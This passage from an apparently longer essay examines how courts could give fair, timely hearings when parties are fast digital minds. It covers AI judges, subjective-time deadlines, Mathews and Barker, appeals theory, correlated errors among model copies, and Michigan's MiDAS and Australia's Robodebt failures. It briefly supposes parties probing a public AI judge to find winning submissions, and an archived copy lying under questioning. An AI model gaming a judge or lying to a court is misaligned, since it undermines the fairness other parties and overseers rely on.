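Fast minds would have more opportunity than humans to study a judge. If the judge were a publicly available model, a party could test many versions of its case on it before filing and submit the one that worked best. Choi's results suggest that this could work. The other side could do the same, which might lead to the kind of escalation that Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan expect among lawyers. A model's high score on cases written by neutral researchers is therefore an upper limit on how well it would do in a contested court.

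### Whether people accept an AI judge

An accurate judge is of limited use if the losing parties regard it as illegitimate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision.

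These improvements would suit a fast court. A hearing before a human judge would feel very long to fast parties, but if the judge runs as fast as they do, a two-hour hearing takes them only two subjective hours. The risk is that a hearing might improve the ratings without affecting the decision. People who read about a proceeding can see that the judge listened, but they can't easily see whether anything the parties said could have changed the result.

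The experiments also recorded attitudes before most people had used a language model, and the participants had nothing at stake. Later evidence on whether people would accept AI judges is patchy. Few people in the Chinese survey that Yicai cites were willing to trust language models with justice. By contrast, the legal commentator David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, writes that he would have let a "judge-bot" decide his traffic ticket if it had ruled immediately. He suggests that courts try AI judges in minor cases where everyone consents. Unlike ratings of imaginary cases, these tests would show what people choose when the alternative is a real delay.

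Posner would still want a person to decide the close calls. In his lecture, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This makes sense for people who share a society with the judge and can criticise or replace him. It is less obvious that a digital mind would want the same, particularly if it had to wait several subjective years for the human to decide.

Emulations would probably start with the attitudes of the people they came from, including any distrust of machines. Minds built in other ways might trust a judge who resembled them and see a human judge as an outsider. Lat reports law professor Frank Pasquale's objection that AI cannot feel and so cannot appreciate the gravity of sentencing someone. A digital mind could make a similar objection to a human judge who had never been copied, paused or left waiting for a subjective century.

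## Fair hearings when the parties run at different speeds

A judge whom both parties accept can still treat one of them unfairly, for instance by giving it too little time to answer. *The New New Courts* (Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh, 2017) argues that online courts could be both fairer and more efficient, whereas court reformers have long assumed that making courts more efficient makes them less fair. It adds that online courts' reliance on algorithms brings new risks. For fast minds, fairness depends largely on which parts of a hearing take time, and whether that time is clock time or thinking time.

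### What takes time in a fair hearing

Due process is the minimum procedure that a court or agency owes a party. The best-known American list of these requirements comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 decision about welfare payments, and is repeated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Before cutting off someone's welfare, the state must give timely notice and its reasons. The person must have a chance to present arguments and confront hostile witnesses, with a lawyer if they want one. An impartial decider must then base the decision only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain it. Trials are also normally public.

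Software can deliver notice of a claim in milliseconds, but the other party needs time to read it, find its evidence and prepare an answer. If the records are digital, a party running at k = 1,000 can do two weeks of preparation in about 20 minutes of clock time. The notice period should start only once the party is running, since a paused mind cannot read.

For a party to be heard, the judge and the parties also need time to think. A spoken hearing works only if they all run at about the same speed. If a human judge took ten seconds to ask a question, a party at k = 1,000 would experience a wait of almost three hours to hear it all. Questioning a human witness would be just as slow.

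A court can test a digital judge's impartiality before the case, so the test takes no time during it. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests using short-lived copies of a mind to detect its unconscious biases. A court could give two copies of one judge files that differ in a single detail, such as whether the buyer is human, and compare the rulings. This test wouldn't work properly on a human judge, who would remember the first file.

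A judge needs time to think through and write reasons, and the loser needs time to read them and decide whether to appeal. If the judge relied on AI, the loser may also need to know how the AI reached its output. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) look to the rights to an explanation in European law to help people contest courts' use of opaque AI.

Publicity is different because it serves people outside the case. Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that whether two systems work "the same way" depends on who is observing them. Washing up by hand and using a dishwasher are equivalent for a child who takes a clean glass the next morning, but not for the parent who does the washing up. Similarly, a fast court could give its parties the same hearing as a slow one, but too quickly for human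 reporters to follow. They could read the transcript only after the ruling had taken effect.

If the parties, judge and witnesses all run equally fast, a full hearing need not take much clock time. Just Security makes a related point: automation may change how courts put procedural rights into practice without making the values behind those rights obsolete. Cases are harder when someone involved is slow.

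### Freezing a fast mind's money

American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure a person is due. Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded that he had recovered and stopped them. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but would have waited more than a year for the result. He argued that he was entitled to the hearing before his benefits stopped.

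The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three considerations:

- **The private interest.** Disabled workers were less likely than people on welfare to need the payments to survive.
- **The risk of error, and how far more procedure would reduce it.** The decision rested mostly on medical reports, which the Court considered reliable on paper.
- **The public cost.** Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the agency would have to keep paying people who turned out to be ineligible.

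Justice Brennan dissented. He called the Court's view of the hardship speculative and noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

Suppose a court suspects the survey seller of taking money from many buyers and sending nothing. It freezes the seller's account for an hour while an official investigates. A human seller might not notice, but at k = 1,000 the freeze lasts about 42 subjective days.

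How much this harms the seller depends partly on whether the court counts clock time or subjective time. The justices in *Mathews* treated the length of a wrongful deprivation as important, and said procedures should fit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". That seems to favour subjective time, although they had no reason to consider a party that runs at a different speed. Mogensen's doubts about felt duration matter less here because much of the harm is practical. If the seller's customers run at its speed, it loses 42 days of trade. If its hardware is billed by clock time, it falls only an hour behind on payments, but that could still be disastrous if the host switches off customers who miss one. *Goldberg* required a hearing before benefits were cut off because people might otherwise lose the means to live while they waited. A court could avoid this danger by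 exempting the seller's running costs from the freeze.

The value of a hearing also depends on whether time is measured subjectively or by the clock. Suppose a court orders 1,000 such freezes, 100 of them by mistake, and a hearing with eight hours of thinking would catch half the mistakes. The hearings would take 8,000 hours of judges' thinking and spare innocent minds 50,000 subjective hours frozen, or only 50 hours by the clock. A human judge would need eight clock hours for each hearing, far longer than the freeze itself. The case for a hearing is therefore strong only if subjective time counts and the judge is fast.

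It would be better to freeze the account at once and start the hearing immediately than to hold even a fast hearing first. The hearing would take eight subjective hours, or 29 seconds on the clock, and a dishonest seller could use that time to empty the account. With the freeze first, an innocent seller would lose eight subjective hours instead of 42 days, and the public would pay for a fast judge instead of a human one on call day and night.

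Precedent does not clearly entitle the seller even to a prompt hearing afterwards, since the Supreme Court let Eldridge wait more than a year. But before his payments stopped, Eldridge had seen the agency's provisional reasons and had a chance to answer them in writing, and he would have received back pay if he had won. The seller gets no warning, and releasing its money later does not restore the trade it lost. Under *Mathews*, the seller therefore has a good argument for a prompt hearing afterwards, though not for a full one beforehand.

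### Speedy trials

The U.S. Supreme Court had considered delay itself four years earlier, in *Barker v. Wingo* (1972). Kentucky took more than five years to try Willie Barker for murder, mainly because prosecutors wanted his alleged accomplice to testify and needed six trials to convict him first. The Court held that judges must weigh the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the accused demanded a trial, and how much the delay harmed the accused, rather than apply a fixed limit in days. Barker lost because he had lost no witnesses to the delay and had not wanted a trial, since he was hoping his alleged accomplice would be acquitted.

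If prosecutors charge the survey seller with fraud and hold it on an isolated computer for a week before its trial, it waits 19 subjective years at k = 1,000.

The Court said that a tolerable delay depends on the circumstances of the case, so the seller's lawyer could argue that speed is one of those circumstances. A fixed limit would help only if its drafters had accounted for fast minds. One federal appeals court required prosecutors to be ready within six months of an arrest, which would be about 500 subjective years for a fast mind.

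Parts of the week would probably count differently depending on the reason for the delay. Waiting for a human witness to travel is a good reason, because the Court accepted that a missing witness can justify delay. Waiting for a human judge is more like a delay caused by an overcrowded court. It is unintended, but it still counts somewhat against the state, which could have provided a faster judge.

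Judges may also consider how often and how forcefully the accused objected, but this would be a poor guide when the accused is a fast mind. If the seller objected once every subjective day, the court would receive a thousand motions every clock day.

The harm would differ most from Barker's. The Court named three interests: avoiding oppressive detention, limiting anxiety and protecting the defence. It considered damage to the defence the most serious because witnesses die and memories fade. For the seller, this may be the least serious of the three, since logs do not deteriorate and human witnesses forget little in a week. Fast witnesses, however, might have changed a great deal in 19 years, unless somebody had saved copies of them. Detention would be much worse, because the seller would spend 19 years in what the Court called "dead time" without having been convicted.

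*Speedy Trial*, a guide from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, says similar concerns may arise when the state takes property. If so, the same factors could apply to a long freeze.

### A human against a fast mind

So far, both sides could in principle have moved at the same speed. They cannot if a human shopkeeper buys the survey from a seller running at k = 1,000. In this example, the court allows two weeks for each reply.

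| Time allowed for a reply | For the shopkeeper | For the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks on the clock | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| Two weeks of the seller's subjective time | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| A compromise between the two | 10.6 hours | 1.2 years |

No single deadline can suit both the shopkeeper and the seller. The compromise is the geometric mean, which is equally unfair to both. It gives the shopkeeper about a thirtieth of the time she needs and makes the seller wait about thirty times as long as it should. At k = 1,000,000, each would be off by a factor of a thousand.

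The shopkeeper could appoint an AI representative that runs at the seller's speed. She would tell it what happened, hand over her records and set the lowest settlement she would accept, and it could argue the case within minutes. This is probably the most practical solution for small claims. However, she would have to pay for the representative, and a poor shopkeeper may get a worse one. She may also object that nobody really heard her. If the seller makes an unexpected allegation, the representative must either guess her answer or stop and ask. Even a five-minute call would make the seller wait three and a half subjective days, but that seems reasonable if it lets her answer.

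The court could instead pause the seller, or slow it to human speed, until the case ends. The seller would experience a normal wait, but its customers would go elsewhere and its skills would go out of date. A human competitor could bring a weak claim just to get the seller paused. The seller could avoid some of this harm by sending a slow copy to the hearing while the original kept working. Running the copy would be cheap if cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects. But the original would still wait decades for the result, and somebody would have to decide what happens to the copy afterwards.

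Separate deadlines would give each party two weeks of its own time, which is two weeks on the clock for the shopkeeper and 20 minutes for the seller. But the seller would still wait 38 subjective years for each of the shopkeeper's replies, and it could use those years to prepare its next argument. Strict page limits would reduce that advantage, but the seller could still spend the 38 years refining a ten-page argument.

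Provisional rulings would shorten the wait for a result. A fast judge could decide within minutes from the contract and the logs, and the shopkeeper could reopen the case within two weeks. The seller could spend the money before she reopens the case, so the seller would have to post a bond, which ties up part of the payment. The shopkeeper might also complain that she has already lost by the time she argues her case. Provisional rulings suit refunds better than irreversible orders, such as those to publish a secret or erase a mind.

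Parties who can buy speed can exploit all these arrangements. If deadlines run on the clock, a rich mind that raises its speed from k = 1,000 to k = 10,000 gets ten times as long to think. Deadlines in subjective time remove that advantage, but a mind that wants to delay could then slow itself to human speed, which would stretch its 20 minutes into two weeks. The court could prevent this by fixing each party's assumed speed when the case begins. A rich mind could also run a hundred copies of itself for two subjective weeks and get nearly four years of work done. To prevent that, the court would have to limit each side's total computing, and perhaps pay for some of the poorer side's computing as legal aid. Enforcing the limit would mean inspecting the parties' hardware, which they might well regard as an invasion of privacy.

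For ordinary money claims, the best arrangement seems to be a representative for the human, a provisional ruling from a fast judge, and a bond. The shopkeeper gets two weeks to object, and most of the seller's cases would presumably end long before then.

### Copies and readable minds as evidence

Courts often have to work out what someone knew or intended. In *Rules*, Hanson proposes asking an archived copy of the person from just before the event. If the survey seller is accused of planning all along to send old figures, the court could start a copy saved that morning and ask what it intends to send. The copy could not have invented an excuse for something it had not yet done. Hanson adds that even shallow mind reading could help courts detect lies and measure pain.

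The copy would be an imperfect witness. The seller might have changed its plans after the copy was saved, and the copy would soon realise it was in court and might lie. Whoever questions it could also restart it a thousand times and report only the most damaging answer, so a court would need to record every run and let both sides attend.

In a criminal case, questioning the copy also raises a problem of self-incrimination. American law does not let the state force accused people to testify against themselves. The copy's answers are useful only because it is so much like the accused, so it would be odd for a prosecutor to rely on that likeness to prove intent and then argue that the copy is somebody else, whom the right to silence doesn't protect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, as earlier and later stages of a human life do. If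 copies share responsibility for a crime, they should presumably share the right to silence too. The objection is weaker in an ordinary contract dispute, because courts can generally make the parties testify.

The copy has interests of its own, whichever view a court takes. It wakes up in a courtroom, cannot go back to the life the original is now living, and may face erasure when the questioning ends. Archiving it again would be kinder than erasing it. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also warn that consent means little if somebody designed the mind to give it. A reasonable rule might let people decide, when they save a copy, whether a court may wake it.

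Hanson's other proposal aims to protect privacy. A police "spur", a short-lived copy made for one task, could search someone's private data, report only whether it found a violation, and then end. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector that forgets what it saw instead of ending. Its code would be open source so that everyone could check how it works. In the survey dispute, the inspector could read the seller's memory and report only whether the seller knew the figures were old.

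A single yes or no reveals very little, but twenty are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so a court would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. If searches were easy and discreet, the authorities might also be tempted to search everyone, and many people would object to that even if no secret was revealed.

A more serious conflict is with the right to a hearing, because *Goldberg* lets people confront hostile witnesses and nobody can cross-examine an inspector that has ended or forgotten the search. If it misread the seller's memory, the seller could not find out how. The court could keep a sealed copy of the inspector for use on appeal, but that copy would retain the seller's secrets. A second inspector, chosen by the seller, could repeat the search without preserving those secrets. A copy of the first inspector would be little use for this, since it would probably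 make the same mistake.

The inspector, too, might have an interest in surviving. Forgetting an hour of work seems much less bad for it than ceasing to exist, so Bostrom and Shulman's version, in which it only forgets, is easier to defend unless the inspector has no experiences or desires.

### Whether the decider has to be human

Many people think that a fair hearing requires a human decider, however good the alternative is. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, examines this view by starting with its opponents. The law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. In his words, "what matters is the result, not the process". Cass Sunstein, also a law professor, emphasises consistency. In one study of American asylum cases, which judges received at random, one judge admitted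 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would treat identical cases identically. (Language models do not always do so, as the Polymarket tests showed.)

Tasioulas replies that people also have reasons to care how a decision is made. For example, you might want to choose your own spouse even if your parents would choose better. He also distinguishes conforming to the law, which means reaching results that fit it, from complying with it, which means being guided by it. An AI judge might conform to the law without being guided by it. Tasioulas says a focus on results leaves out the values of explainability, answerability and reciprocity, but he does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

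These values do not obviously require a human judge. If being answerable means that the parties can question and criticise the judge, and that the judge bears some consequence for judging badly, an emulation could qualify. It might even be more answerable to a fast mind than a human would be, because it could explain itself within the same subjective day. If reciprocity means that judge and party live under the same law and could one day change places, a digital party has a fairly good argument for a digital judge. Similarly, Hanson thinks the law's "reasonable person" would probably be an emulation in a society of emulations.

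A current language model serving as judge can produce an explanation on request, but unlike a human judge, it has no career or reputation to lose, and nobody has established that it has a life the law could govern. Its developer could answer for it, as an employer answers for staff, but the parties would then be dealing with a company rather than their judge.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, compares law with surgery. We accept a successful operation as surgery whether a person or a robot performs it, but law's authority may depend on human participation and deliberation as well as on correct results. Even an AI that reasoned exactly like a judge might then fail to produce law in the full sense. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, takes a similar view of construction disputes in England. He argues that adjudication is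 a human practice of responsible judgment, so better technology would not settle whether the state should enforce an AI's decision.

Both arguments are strongest when humans are the ones who have to obey. If law gets its authority from the practices of the community it governs, a community of digital minds could give its own law authority. An emulated judge who deliberates and takes responsibility would fit Meliniotis's description except for the word "human". Still, digital parties might have reasons to avoid a judge too much like themselves. Hanson warns that clans of copies may form even stronger coalitions than families do, so courts would have to work harder to keep them from influencing decisions. A judge copied from the same person as one of the parties should not hear the case.

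In a dispute between a human and a digital mind, each might want a judge of its own kind. A panel with one of each would look fair, but it could work only as fast as its human member.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction has precisely defined that right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) explains that he finds each of the usual justifications for the right inadequate and would replace it with a right to a better decision, whether by a human or a machine. This would suit fast minds, who could argue that a prompt decision is better than a late one. But applying it would require measuring which decisions are better, and most of the experiments so far treat human rulings as the correct answers.

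### What European law requires

The European Union comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban on such decisions with exceptions, for instance where a contract makes automation necessary or the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the decision.

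The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. An early draft from the member states dropped the planned rewrite of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

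The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in out-of-court dispute resolution. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision, but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles.

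These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Neither law provides for digital minds as parties. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so the survey seller could not invoke it, but the human shopkeeper could. Even if she had agreed to an automated ruling, she could ask for a human to review it. If the reviewer took one working day to reply, the seller would wait almost three subjective years.

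## Appeals and the correction of mistakes

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes if it decides enough cases. Suppose a platform decided 60 million disputes a year, the number eBay reportedly handled around 2010, and got 1 percent of them wrong. It would make 600,000 wrong decisions a year, or more than 1,600 a day. Paying people to recheck all 60 million decisions would defeat the purpose of automation, so the platform would need another way to find the wrong ones.

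### Letting the losers find the errors

Courts mostly rely on the losing party to find mistakes. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why this can work. Losers often know things that the court doesn't, for example that the other side forged a delivery log. If an appeals panel can usually confirm a real mistake, wronged losers have a better chance of winning than losers who deserved to lose, so they have more reason to appeal. The panel then hears a small group of cases that contains many of the errors. This may cost less than making first decisions more accurate, which would require extra work in every case.

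Say the survey dispute is worth $600, and the panel reverses 80 percent of wrong decisions and 30 percent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $480 on average to a wronged loser and $180 to one who deserved to lose. If appealing costs $300, only wronged losers should do it. Let g be the amount at stake, q the chance that the panel reverses a wrong decision and r the chance that it reverses a correct one. The theory then requires that

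*rg < cost of appealing < qg*

Cheap automatic appeals would break this condition. If an appeal cost a dollar, nearly every loser would file one. If the panel reheard all 60 million cases, it would correct 480,000 of the 600,000 errors but also reverse 30 percent of the 59.4 million correct decisions, creating about 17.8 million new errors. It would do more good than harm only if it reversed fewer than 0.8 percent of the correct decisions. A fast court might be able to copy its appeal judges for almost nothing, but it should not make appeals free unless those judges are extremely accurate.

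A fee would discourage weak appeals, but it would also block strong appeals by losing parties who can't afford it. A deposit that appellants get back if they win works better. In the survey example, any deposit between about $260 and $2,400 would deter losing parties with weak appeals but not those with strong ones, while an ordinary fee would have to be between $180 and $480. Appellants would still have to provide the money until the appeal is decided, but a court could lend it to them.

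Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that Shavell's theory treats judges as automatons. If only wronged losers appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse every decision without reading the file. Every loser would then appeal, and appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell suggested a rule against drawing this inference, but Schwartz doubts that a rational judge would follow it. The problem is easier to solve with software, since a court could mix appeals with randomly chosen cases and not tell the judge which were which.

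Losers also appeal too often because other people pay part of the cost. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) gives an example in which an appeal costs $100,000, the appellant pays $40,000 of that, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant gains from any appeal with more than a 16 percent chance of success, but society gains only if the chance is above 40 percent. About three quarters of American appeals fail.

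Shavell would let losing parties first request a cheap preliminary review, in which the appeals court briefly examines the case to decide whether it deserves a full appeal. If this review costs $20,000, it is the best option for cases with a 23 to 69 percent chance of success on appeal. Weaker cases should end, and stronger ones should go straight to a full appeal. If the review were free, the range would widen to 10–90 percent. So a fast court should probably use cheap software to screen appeals rather than to rehear every case. The court would then overturn a correct decision only if the screener and the full panel both made a mistake.

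Appeals may also improve first decisions. Shavell argues elsewhere that judges decide better when they know a higher body may reverse them. But human judges might take less care if they expected someone else to catch their mistakes. A language model has no reputation to protect, so its developer would have to train it on past reversals to get the improvement Shavell describes.

### Panels of judges and panels of copies

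A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4 percent, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. A majority of seven is right 96.7 percent of the time, which is one attraction of Kleros's larger appeal juries. But seven identical copies given the same file are still right only 80 percent of the time, because when one is wrong they all are. (Copies of a language model may differ a little if their output is partly random. Voting removes some of that randomness, but not the mistakes they all tend to make.)

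Most panels would fall in between. In the table, the judges all give the same answer in some share of cases and err independently in the rest. Each judge's accuracy is fixed at 80 percent.

| Share of cases in which the judges think alike | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| A quarter | 87.2% | 92.5% |
| Half | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

If the judges think alike in half of all cases, even a panel of a million can be right at most 90 percent of the time, about as often as a panel of three independent judges.

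Using copies as judges also removes the warning that disagreement provides. When three independent judges agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time. When they split, which happens in 48 percent of cases, the court knows the case is hard and can review it. Copies nearly always agree, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Even a panel of independent judges does worse than a single judge in cases that mislead most of them. If each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of seven has a 29 percent chance.

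A court could regain some independence by using different models, but perhaps less than it hoped, because models learn from much the same text. The three models that Pawar and colleagues tested came from different companies, but all leaned towards the complainant in domain-name disputes.

Giving the judges different data may help more. Seven models that read the same faulty delivery log will probably all conclude that the survey arrived, whereas a judge who also checks the buyer's server might find that it didn't. Changes in procedure can help too. The court could ask one judge to look for reasons a draft ruling is wrong, or give half the panel the seller's arguments first. To see how well this works, it could test the judges on cases with known answers and count how often they got the same case wrong.

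### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency made similar mistakes tens of thousands of times while using software called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process in detail. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records and sent claimants a questionnaire if the two did not match. They had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. MiDAS, which had no way to judge intent, treated a failure to reply as fraud. It did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even from people who said they had not meant to give false information.

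MiDAS then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times as much. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it seized their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo $34,475, including a penalty of $28,380, because she had not answered a questionnaire. It had posted the questionnaire to her online account ten months after her benefits ended, when she had little reason to check it.

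The claimants alleged that the agency itself caused some mismatches because MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over each quarter, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an earlier decision in the same lawsuit. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first few weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks on benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that software had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had found that 93 percent were wrong. The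 agency said most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Many may therefore have owed a repayment but not the penalty.

Human investigators seem to have reduced the errors, though their cases may have been different to begin with. They were not fully independent of the software, because staff who made fraud findings applied the same "logic trees". A consulting firm had advised the agency to use the software only to recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review.

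Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from this period. Even if every one had overturned a wrong finding, appeals would have caught only about a tenth of the wrong findings. Shavell's theory assumes that losers know they have lost, but many of these people did not. The agency sent letters to old addresses, and did not tell people in its notices that they could appeal late if they had a good reason. The claimants also alleged that the agency ignored written appeals and left well over 90 percent of calls about appeals unanswered.

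Appealing on time did not necessarily help either. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman on 3 December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void on 30 September 2015, 301 days after making them. For a mind running at k = 1,000, that wait would have lasted more than 800 subjective years.

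Only pressure on the whole system stopped MiDAS. The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, during a federal lawsuit that challenged them, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The settlement required the state to suspend collections and review past findings, and a new law banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Congressman Sander Levin also pressed for a review of every case.

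The agency had little financial reason to look for errors itself. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the state legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

Compensation took much longer. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages. Bridget McCormack, then chief justice and now head of the American Arbitration Association, joined the majority. The lawsuit covered only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). About 3,000 people were to share $20 million (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The Michigan Attorney General announced final approval of the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the automated findings began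 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then honestly claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. The government asked such people to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

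When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Unlike in Michigan, an appeal exposed the basic error fairly early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they applied only to the person who had appealed. A government challenge to his ruling might have led to a published decision, but the government did not challenge it and kept using averages. In 2019 it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left little for the court to decide.

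Deanna Amato's test case succeeded in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. This was two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, or about 2,700 subjective years at k = 1,000. The government announced refunds in May 2020, settled the class action that November and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

The errors in Michigan and Australia were correlated, like those of a panel of copies, because faulty rules in each place produced thousands of them. Appeals are better at catching scattered mistakes than correlated ones. One successful appeal can reveal that a rule is wrong, but this helps other people only if someone has a duty to look for similar cases.

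### What a late reversal costs

At k = 1,000, a wrong ruling that a court corrects after one clock day has stood for 2.7 subjective years. Suppose the court wrongly lets the survey seller keep the buyer's $600. Even in an economy that doubled every month, about $14 in interest would make up for the growth the buyer missed. But the seller may have spent the money or gone out of business. Other buyers may have paid the seller in advance because the court had cleared it, and the original buyer may have closed for lack of cash. Ordering a refund would not undo all of this harm.

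A wrong ruling can also spread if other judges follow it. The million fast minds in the earlier queueing example would file about 27,000 cases a day. If 1 percent of those cases depended on the same point of law, a one-day delay in correcting the ruling would produce about 270 more wrong decisions, and a 30-day delay more than 8,000. Precedent that changes quickly makes this worse, because parties and judges rely on new rules before anyone has had much time to criticise them.

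### Remedies and finality

Every way of correcting mistakes delays or weakens finality, the point at which the parties can treat a decision as settled and plan around it. In disputes about money, escrow delays finality least. Whoever holds the disputed sum keeps it until the time for an appeal has passed. If the parties have one subjective week to appeal, the winner waits only ten minutes of clock time. A similar rule in Michigan would have stopped the agency from taking Bauserman's tax refund before it answered his protest. But escrow cannot protect things that nobody can hold in advance, such as a good reputation.

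Staged enforcement extends this idea by carrying out the most easily reversed parts of a decision first. Michigan could have asked Cahoo to repay the $7,095 it said it had overpaid her, and postponed the penalty until somebody had examined her intent. But this leaves both sides unsure of the final amount for some time, and a dishonest losing party can use the delay to hide assets.

Random audits catch errors that nobody appeals. If Michigan had checked 20 of its computer-only findings at random, it could have expected to reverse 17, which would have been ample warning. On a platform with a 1 percent error rate, an audit of 10,000 cases would find about 100 mistakes and measure the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it would leave almost all the other mistakes in place. The auditors would need different rules and models from the original judges, or they would approve the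 same errors. An audit that only measures errors leaves every decision final. If it also reopens the cases it samples, some winners will lose their money even though their opponents never complained.

Automatic reopening would have helped most in Michigan and Australia. When an appeal shows that a rule is wrong, the court reopens every decision that relied on it, without waiting for anyone to ask. This makes decisions much less final, since one ruling can unsettle thousands of cases. It is easiest to justify when a government took the money, because repaying it takes nothing from an innocent opponent. In a private dispute, the refund would have to come from someone who won in good faith, perhaps many subjective years earlier. A compensation fund paid for by court fees might be fairer. Reopening can also spread an error to many cases if the appeal judges were wrong.

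This risk is a reason to separate appeals in individual cases from reviews of the rules. A fast panel, using different models from the first judge, could settle each appeal within a few subjective days. A slower body, perhaps including humans, could study the audits and the pattern of appeals, and only this body could reopen cases in bulk. The parties would get a prompt decision, but they could not be sure that their case would stay closed. If a review of a bad rule took 30 clock days, the rule would stay in force for 82 subjective years unless the reviewers could suspend it during the review.

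### What a court can undo for a digital mind

Money is fairly easy to restore because one dollar is as good as another. An edit to a mind would be harder to undo. A court might convict the survey seller of fraud and order engineers to remove its desire to deceive, only for an appeal to clear the seller one clock day later. If the court had saved a copy before the edit, it could restore the seller as it was. But the seller would have lived 2.7 subjective years since then, and restoring the copy would erase everything it had learned and every relationship it had formed in that time. Engineers might be able to reverse only the edit, though this would probably get harder as the seller formed new memories and habits that depended on it.

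Asking the seller what it wants may not settle the matter, because the edit could have changed its answer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a mental change and then approve or veto it. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A veto would work well a few subjective hours after the edit, but after 2.7 years the saved state would be deciding whether to erase a mind with a life of its own. The court could let both live, but they would then have competing claims to the same money, contracts and name.

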